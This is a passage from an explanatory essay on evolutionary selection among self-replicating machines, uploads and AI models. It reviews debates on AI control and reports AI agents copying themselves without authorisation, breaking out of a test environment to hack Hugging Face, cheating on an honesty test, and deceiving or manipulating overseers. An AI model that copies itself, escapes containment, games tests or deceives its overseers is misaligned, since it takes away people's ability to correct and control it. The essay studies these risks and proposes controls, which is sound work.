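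Engineers could make the failure less likely by building in several limits. If any one of three circuits can stop a device from replicating, and each circuit is independently missing from one device in a million, then only one device in 10¹⁸ lacks all three. A device that has lost one circuit copies itself no faster than the rest, so selection doesn't help the faults accumulate. But a single cause, such as a mistake in the design of the signal the circuits respond to, could disable all three.

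Bostrom's example involves a new mutation, but an unlimited device could also be present from the start. Exact copying would then pass on the defect unchanged. The effect of selection among exact copies therefore depends on which types are in the starting population and how unequally they reproduce.

| Starting population, with perfect copying | Does selection change the mix of types? | Does it build new complex adaptations? | Could its effects matter to people? |
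|---|---|---|---|
| One type | No | No | No |
| Several types that reproduce equally | No, though chance may | No | No |
| A rare type with a 1% advantage, and 132 doublings | Slightly | No | Probably not |
| The same type, with turnover that never stops | Almost completely | No | Yes, if the types differ in ways people care about |
| One device with no limit among many that have one | Almost completely, within hours | No | Yes |

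So perfect copying rules out new complex adaptations whatever the starting mix, but it rules out change altogether only if no type outbreeds another.

### Colonists at a frontier

The doubling calculation assumes that every device finds fresh material in every generation. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) notes that reproduction cannot stay exponential, because each entity takes up space. Most devices in a growing clump are surrounded by other devices. For the goo to eat the Earth in 132 doublings, some of its descendants must move about 150 km per generation to reach the far side of the planet, 20,000 km away over the surface. If offspring settle within 100 metres of their parents, a line needs at least 200,000 generations to get there.

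The minimum is therefore 132 generations. A population that spreads in short hops goes through many more generations along its outer edge, which gives existing types much longer to outrun one another.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) analyses such an edge on an interstellar scale. In its model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and grows into a colony that launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over empty oases, so the first seed to land at one keeps it. Each colony has to decide how long to grow before launching seeds, how fast they should fly and how well to protect them from dust and radiation.

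Let x be the distance from one colony to the next and T the time from one landing to the next, including growth and flight. If a colony launches N seeds, and it takes A launches on average for one seed to survive the journey, the colony founds N/A new colonies. Among strategies for which N/A is at least 1, the one with the largest x/T dominates the leading edge.

Suppose that all oases are 10 light years apart and that seeds fly at a tenth of the speed of light, so each flight takes 100 years. One type of colony grows for 50 years and then launches 1,000 seeds, of which ten survive. Another type launches after 25 years, when it can launch only 100 seeds, and one survives. The late launchers multiply tenfold in each generation, while the early launchers only replace themselves. But the early launchers advance 10 light years every 125 years, and the late launchers take 150 years to go as far.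 After 15,000 years, the early launchers are 1,200 light years from home, 200 light years ahead of the late launchers.

In the 1998 model, colonists at the leading edge convert all their spare reproduction into speed, and on average one seed from each colony survives. These colonists are few, but they reach every new star first. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson had instead expected competition to favour the highest feasible growth rate and leave slow travellers outnumbered.

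The sturdiness of seeds also matters a great deal in the model. If the chance of destruction is the same for every light year, halving that chance replaces the overall survival rate with its square root. So if one plain seed in a trillion survives, a trillion plain seeds are worth as much as a million that are twice as penetrating, or a thousand that are four times as penetrating.

Hanson assumed that colonists' values would have "sufficient diversity or mutability". Either is enough, and exact copying removes only mutability. Selection has no variation to act on only if everyone who leaves home is equally patient, in which case the frontier advances at the slower speed.

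The length of the hops also matters, because it determines the number of generations. A wave that crosses a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in hops of 10 light years goes through 10,000 generations. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's model with a plan for long-range colonisation that uses few generations and limited resources. Selection has less opportunity to act over few generations, although the paper adds that competition inside the colonising civilisation might still change its strategy.

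Selection for speed might dominate the frontier but not most of the space colonists had already crossed. When Hanson discussed a draft with the Extropians in March 1998, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked whether the regions behind the frontier might stay relatively untouched. Hanson doubted they would for very long, but said one would have to work out a model. In the July 1998 version, he predicted that few colonists would remain far behind the frontier and that any stragglers would hurry to catch up. A wave could therefore leave large quiet regions full of unused resources, and Hanson thought the Earth might be in one.

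### Bostrom's remedy

Colonists could also agree not to race. Hanson (2008) argued that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants, from the rapacious to the careful, depends on how strongly they coordinate. Bostrom had reached a similar view in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), where he also directly answered the argument from exact copying.

The paper describes a future with "uploads", human minds copied from brains into computers. In one scenario, uploads outsource more and more of their abilities. An upload doesn't need to know arithmetic if it can hire an arithmetic module, and eventually it can hire modules to make its decisions too. Uploads that keep doing everything for themselves lose out to more efficient rivals. The result could be a rich and complex economy in which nobody is conscious. In the other scenario, minds remain conscious, but the fittest do only repetitive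 work, and play, love, art and friendship disappear.

Bostrom granted most of what Yudkowsky would later say about copying, including the case for encrypted nanodevices, and thought uploads could check several times that a copy matched the original before running it. But he listed other ways new types could arise, including learning, deliberate enhancement and unexpected effects of combining modules. Preventing all of these might require a completely static society. He also argued that preventing mutants would be useless if the original population already contained people eager to copy themselves and work without rest, because their copies would come to dominate. He thought some living humans would surely copy themselves and work in this way.

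Uploads would not face the limit that stops grey goo. An upload can copy itself almost instantly, so Bostrom expected a freely reproducing population to outgrow the economy and drive average income down towards subsistence. Diamond devices can sit still for billions of years, but a running mind needs power and computer time. If minds that can't pay for these are switched off, others can take over their hardware, which provides the turnover that the goo lacks.

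Losing such a competition need not mean extinction. Suppose that hard workers and hobbyists start with equal resources, and that the workers' resources grow by 10 per cent a year and the hobbyists' by 9. After 500 years, the hobbyists would have about 1 per cent of the total. They would also have more than 10¹⁸ times their starting resources, so the process needs enormous room for growth. Bostrom considered even a steadily declining share a disaster, because the rest of the resources could have supported lives worth living. The hobbyists might also lose what they had if their rivals became strong enough to take it.

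Bostrom's remedy was to change which types are fit. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that enjoy their lives, so that such minds always had somewhere to flourish. But a country that did this alone would fall behind countries that pursued only output, and selection would continue among countries. He concluded that only a singleton, with no outside competitors, could control evolution in the long run. It might be a world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code with provisions for its own enforcement.

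In terms of Price's equation, a singleton would reduce the covariance between unwanted traits and reproduction without requiring any change in copying accuracy. It would therefore prevent harmful selection more directly than error correction does, but it is much harder to build than a checksum. It would also have to recognise which traits were spreading and be right about which were worth protecting.

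### What selection would make creatures want

Hanson returned to the subject in "Evolved Desires", a post he wrote on 5 December 2008 during a long debate with Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints it with the comments. Hanson first distinguished possible futures with a singleton from those with competing powers. If powers compete, he argued, some strategies for perpetuating oneself will come to dominate, so one can use selection to predict what future creatures will want.

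His main example was their attitude to risk. Suppose a lineage can keep its present size or take a gamble that multiplies it by 2.2 or by 0.4 with equal probability. The gamble multiplies a lineage by 1.3 on average, but one that takes it 100 times and wins half the time ends up multiplied by 0.88⁵⁰, or about 0.0017. A few very lucky lineages keep the average high while nearly all the rest shrink. Over many such rounds, selection favours creatures that maximise the expected logarithm of their growth, which is negative for this gamble.

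The conclusion changes if members of the lineage gamble separately. If a million exact copies each gamble independently, their total number will grow by almost exactly 30 per cent, so they should all accept the gamble. Hanson therefore expected evolved creatures to be terrified of global catastrophes but indifferent to contests among their own close relatives.

Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, thought this caution might disappear in a final battle. The resources within reach are finite, so a lineage that wanted as large a share as possible would value a 1 per cent chance of getting everything as highly as a guaranteed 1 per cent share. It might then risk a war for the solar system. Hanson answered that no creature could have evolved an attitude to a final battle, because selection has had no series of final battles to act on.

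Yudkowsky accepted the mathematics of repeated gambles but not the conclusion about values. He argued that a creature that simply wants as many descendants as possible will also be cautious if it expects many more gambles, so selection cannot favour one that values caution for its own sake, because evolution "requires visible differences of behavior on which to operate". Shulman added that an intelligent creature that directly wants descendants could change its behaviour as soon as its environment changed, without mutation or selection. Even exact copies can therefore adapt in a single generation if they are clever enough and want to spread.

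Hanson's later post *On Evolved Values* is consistent with Yudkowsky's point. It argues that selection favours beliefs and values that produce roughly the same behaviour as accurate beliefs and a desire for many descendants, at least in the environments where the selection took place. Bostrom's hobbyists could therefore avoid being selected against if they postponed all play and worked as hard as their rivals for as long as the competition lasted. Selection would then favour neither group, and exact copying would preserve the hobbyists' love of play until they had a chance to act on it.

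## Who does the selecting in today's AI populations

In most cases, people choose which of today's AI models to copy, alter and delete, whereas Bostrom's workers and hobbyists decide for themselves when to make copies. Since 2023 researchers have disagreed about whether people's choices amount to natural selection, and about how long people will keep making them. Parts of this dispute bear directly on Yudkowsky's premises about variation, heredity and design, though much of it concerns the dangers of AI in general.

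### Any resemblance above zero

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. He expects variation because armies, companies and private users will adapt AI models to different purposes. He also expects differential fitness, because people will copy and imitate some of the results more than others. He calls the third condition, heredity, "retention", and counts it as present if a new system's makers copied an earlier system, learned from it or were influenced by it in any way. Even a model trained from scratch qualifies, because developers reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. He says any retention above zero is enough for natural selection to apply.

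Yudkowsky's 2007 list asked for high-fidelity inheritance over a long range. A simple model shows how far apart the two standards are. Suppose that in every generation selection raises the average of some trait among the parents by an amount S. The offspring keep only a fraction r of their parents' distance from a baseline, such as the behaviour that the usual training data would produce anyway. If the population is a distance D above the baseline, the next generation will be r(D + S) above it. The trait stops rising when D = r(D + S), which gives

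D = rS/(1 − r)

If offspring keep 10 per cent of the distance, selection cannot accumulate more than about a ninth of what it adds in a single generation. The limit is one generation's worth at 50 per cent, nine generations' worth at 90 per cent and 99 generations' worth at 99 per cent, and there is no limit only at 100 per cent.

Any retention lets selection shift a population a little, as Hendrycks says, but low retention keeps the shifts from adding up, as Yudkowsky says. If each version keeps 90 per cent of a difference, only 1.5 per cent of it is left after 40 versions. This weakens Hendrycks's argument that fast development doesn't undermine retention, since each version still resembles the one just before it.

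Hendrycks's argument requires more retention for some traits than for others. He predicts that the most successful AIs will be "selfish", meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information, often at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. In one of his examples, some companies tell their AIs not to break the law, and less scrupulous ones tell theirs not to get caught. The second instruction leaves an AI more options, so the companies using it may win business and be copied by others. This requires very little cumulative selection, because the trait comes from one short instruction. He also expects AIs that manipulate their overseers and make themselves hard to remove from power grids and financial systems. Those abilities are complicated, so unless cumulative selection builds them, they must come from training or design.

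Hendrycks rejects the premise that AIs will vary little, without discussing copying errors. He imagines a laboratory, OpenMind, that discovers how to build human-level AI and sells the algorithm so cheaply that nobody develops a rival. Nearly all advanced AIs then reflect the intentions of its trustworthy researchers. This is close to the uniform population that exact copying would preserve. Hendrycks thinks it is highly improbable because different customers want different machines.

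He also expects far more generations than Yudkowsky allowed for nanodevices. He writes that future AIs might modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and that millions or billions of generations could pass in a human lifetime. At 1,000 generations an hour, about 700 million would pass in 80 years, and the thousand that Yudkowsky allows for each part of a complex adaptation would take an hour.

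Selection can act on a modification every 3.6 seconds only if the effects on copying appear that quickly. An automatic test might be fast enough. If buyers need a month to notice that one AI is better than another, the market provides only 960 rounds of selection in 80 years, however often the AIs rewrite themselves.

### More and less Darwinian populations

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they regard those conditions as a minimum that very different processes can meet. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which places populations along several scales. In the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution, variation is abundant, small changes usually have small effects, success depends more on an individual's own characteristics than on luck, and copying is accurate but not perfect.

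Yudkowsky's two 2007 examples are both marginal cases of natural selection, because corporations resemble their parents too loosely and nanodevices would resemble theirs too closely. For AI models, fidelity depends on the method of copying, since duplicating a file is far more faithful than distilling a model.

Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks doesn't make clear where the mutations in AI evolution would come from. The mutations might be copying errors or deliberate changes by designers, and they might be tiny alterations or wholesale replacements. Boudry and Friederich expect large, planned changes to matter most, because engineers have some understanding of what a change will do before they make it. They consider this directedness the most important difference between AI development and ordinary Darwinian evolution.

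The history of web browsers, which Hendrycks offers as an example of evolution outside biology, fits their description well. Engineers added tabs and pop-up blockers deliberately, not through chance errors, but competition decided which browser most people used. Users moved from Internet Explorer to Chrome, and Microsoft's newer browser, Edge, now uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

Hendrycks recognises that people oversee AI development, but he expects competition to make their oversight ineffective. A company might check its AI's decisions carefully at first, go months without needing to correct any, and then drop the checks to save money. Rivals that kept their checks would fall behind. He thinks natural selection would determine which designs survive once human safety measures had weakened in this way.

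Boudry and Friederich argue that even fierce competition differs from blind selection, because buyers and developers can foresee consequences and choose the traits they want. Breeders have made most dogs gentle by stopping aggressive ones from reproducing, but they have also bred some dogs to attack other animals, so the direction of selection depends on the breeder. An article on Human Progress defines domesticated animals as those whose reproduction humans control. Feral animals have escaped that control, and house cats are only partly domesticated because most of them roam. Boudry's Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) applies the same test to AI.

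Price's equation applies equally to domesticated and feral populations. If docile models get twice as many copies as disobedient ones, docility covaries positively with relative fitness, whoever or whatever caused the difference. Hendrycks can therefore call this natural selection without mathematical error, but he still has to show that the covariance favours selfishness. Boudry and Friederich agree with him that selection would probably favour selfishness if AIs came to reproduce without human supervision.

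### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the dispute reached PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. The virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry warned about "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes two kinds of scenario. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, success depends on whatever helps a system spread in an open environment.

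Most current uses of evolution in AI are of the first kind. Researchers use it to improve prompts and learning algorithms, for example, and they choose the tests themselves. Tierra is of the second kind because Ray set no goals for his programs, which competed for memory and processor time. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports several of the paper's caveats: people still maintain AI systems, deployment policies still limit the systems' open-ended evolution, and the breeder scenario is less likely to end in catastrophe.

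Müller and his colleagues think that some current work, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, is nevertheless edging towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which of its agents have offspring. He is right that people control reproduction there, but one of those agents cheated on a test of honest reporting, so people who choose the test don't always get the trait they wanted.

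Boudry condensed this essay into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. In *Reply to Boudry*, published on 2 July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) write that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation. They regard this as an opening for uncontrolled evolution, not yet a result of it. A reader of Boudry's next essay, *What Does AI Want?*, raised another incident, in which agents driven by OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face. By Boudry's definition, a system that breaks out is feral only if it also escapes human control over its reproduction.

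### Where the heritable differences come from

Yudkowsky's case about nanodevices treats copying errors as the main source of new variation. None of the later writers relies on them.

| Position | Main source of heritable differences | Expected size of the differences |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, on nanodevices | Errors that escape correction | Almost none |
| Hendrycks | Customisation, redesign and imitation | Anything that leaves some resemblance |
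| Boudry and Friederich | Mainly deliberate design, though they leave the question open | Often large leaps |
| Müller and colleagues | Learned changes, adapters, merges and borrowed code | Useful changes, found faster than random mutation would find them |

According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues expect AI systems to record what they learn in a form their descendants inherit. Such systems could also draw on huge libraries of public code and reason about which new function would help them survive or copy themselves. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says in its statement *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that evolvable AI could improve itself by design without waiting for random mutations.

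Yudkowsky argued that design is so fast that selection would add little to complex machinery, while these researchers argue that the same speed could make AI evolution alarmingly fast. The two claims are compatible. If an AI designed its descendants to spread as widely as possible, their machinery for spreading would come from design rather than selection, consistent with Yudkowsky's conclusion. Selection would only have to favour that AI over rivals that designed their descendants for something else, which could take just a few generations.

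The two camps also interpret borrowing between lineages differently. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection "loses traction" when developers share improvements freely, because family trees become tangled. Müller and colleagues compare such sharing to bacteria acquiring genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that bacteria that acquire genes this way don't have to wait for the right mutation.

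Suppose that two model families are equally common, and that one gets 20 per cent more copies because it has a better module for writing code. If the other family's developers add the module, the first family stops gaining. Measured by family, selection has stopped, but the module has gone from half the models to all of them in a single step. Borrowing removes some of the differences between lineages, but it also brings together useful parts that arose separately. A developer can copy all of these parts into one program right away, whereas interdependent genes must each spread through the population first.

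Boudry thinks AI is still a long way from evolving a drive to dominate. He argues that such a drive must be either programmed or produced by thousands of generations of blind selection, and that it doesn't come automatically with greater intelligence. When *Evolvable AI* raised the possibility of a "Wuhan moment", he objected that the virus behind the COVID-19 pandemic came from a lineage that had undergone hundreds of millions of years of selection in wild animals, whereas AI has been domesticated throughout its history. Müller and colleagues answered that they had made the comparison because people had known the possible routes to a new disease in advance and could have regulated them.

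Thousands of generations is a reasonable estimate if selection has to build the drive from nothing. But language models have learned from the writing of people who deceive, bargain and fear death, so they can already reproduce much of the relevant behaviour. Boudry himself explains apparent deception by AI models this way, saying that a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will continue the story. He calls this the mere appearance of deception, because a deployed model gains nothing from deceiving and its future copies don't depend on how well it deceives.

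But selection can favour deception even if the deceiver has no motives. Hendrycks gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. The fluke has no plan, but flukes that do this leave more offspring. If models that mislead their evaluators got more copies, misleading behaviour would spread whatever its psychological explanation. Boudry's better answer is that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception currently reduces a model's fitness. However, this applies only to deception the companies notice.

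### When there are many breeders

Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestication seems to depend on somebody being in charge of the breeding. Müller and colleagues object that anybody can copy and modify an open model, and that selection continues after release. The developer may select for docility, but platforms that use the model may then select for whatever holds attention or evades filters, and attackers may select for offensive ability.

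Boudry replies that this is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the old varieties of crops and dogs, often without a conscious plan. Their differing preferences made dogs more varied, and he expects the same diversity of preferences to make AIs less likely to all turn selfish. He compares people who breed harmful AIs to tobacco companies that design addictive cigarettes, because in both cases the harm comes from human aims.

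His argument about diversity works for preferences that differ from one buyer to the next, since these largely cancel out across a population, but not for preferences that nearly everyone shares. Buyers who disagree about everything else may all favour a model that seems useful, and Hendrycks lists merely appearing useful among the traits that could help an AI spread.

It also matters whether the developer can select more than once. Suppose a developer removes nearly all the manipulative models from a family before releasing it, leaving 1 per cent, and users then copy the manipulative ones three times as often as the others. After five rounds of copying, manipulative models make up 71 per cent of the family. If the developer could remove nine in ten of them in every round, their ratio to the others would fall by 70 per cent each round, and they would soon be gone. A company can keep selecting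 this way if it runs its models only on its own servers, but it gives up most of that power if it publishes the weights.

Müller and colleagues also worry that even careful AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help an AI escape. Farmers selected for traits such as woolliness or milk, which didn't help animals escape. Boudry points to chess programs, which have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that writes software and uses the internet has many more ways to affect whether people copy it or switch it off.

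Breeders can also select only for traits they observe. Müller and colleagues argue that evaluators of complex AI will have to judge it by its outward behaviour, which limits their ability to test for rare catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts this but replies that dog breeders worked the same way for millennia without knowing any genetics.

Exact copying makes the problem worse for AI than it was for dogs. If a model fails disastrously in one task out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing the fault. If a million exact copies then do 100 tasks a day each, the failure happens about 1,000 times a day. A breeder's unnoticed mistake affects only one dog until it has puppies, and not all of them will inherit it.

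### Controlling reproduction

Müller and colleagues want people to control replication directly. They propose requiring human approval before an AI system can deploy or host itself. They would also treat model variants as genetic material, recording where adapters and merges came from, and use routine testing to put deception at a disadvantage. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that they want central human control over AI reproduction, and that this control must be "absolute and complete".

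They ask for so much because imperfect control can favour whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a defence removes 99 per cent of an escaped program's copies in each round but misses a variant that starts as one copy in a million. If both kinds otherwise copy themselves equally fast, the ratio of evaders to ordinary copies rises a hundredfold per round and reaches one to one after three rounds.

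This rule depends on variation among the copies. If all the copies are identical and no evading variant ever arises, the defence cannot select for evasion. It will eventually eliminate the program as long as the survivors multiply less than a hundredfold between rounds. Error correction in an escaped program would therefore help the people trying to remove it, unless the program could already evade them or could redesign itself.

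Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter PNAS published on 10 July, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody makes it measurable. They would assess an AI system for five properties:

- the ability to create new instances of itself
- prompts, memories, tools or other features that persist and pass to later versions
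- ways of varying those features, such as fine-tuning, merging or self-modification
- pressures that favour some variants, including tests, market success and evasion
- access to an environment, for example through browsers or cloud computers

They also recommend cryptographically signed versions of agents that their developers can revoke. Like the hash check on a nanodevice's blueprint, a signature would expose any change to the signed file. Yudkowsky expected well-made machines to copy exactly, whereas here people would enforce exact copying as a rule. The signature would have to cover memories and prompts as well as weights, or an agent could pass on what it had learned without altering the signed file.

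For the most part, a system either has each of the five properties or lacks it. Unlike Yudkowsky's list, they don't cover how faithfully features persist over many generations or how quickly new versions replace old ones, so a system could have all five and still undergo very little cumulative selection. But Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering system prompts, memories, tools, adapters and merges. If these records also included a count of each version's descendants, researchers could use them to calculate both terms of Price's equation for a real population of AI agents, and check whether the traits that gained copies in one generation kept their advantage in the next.
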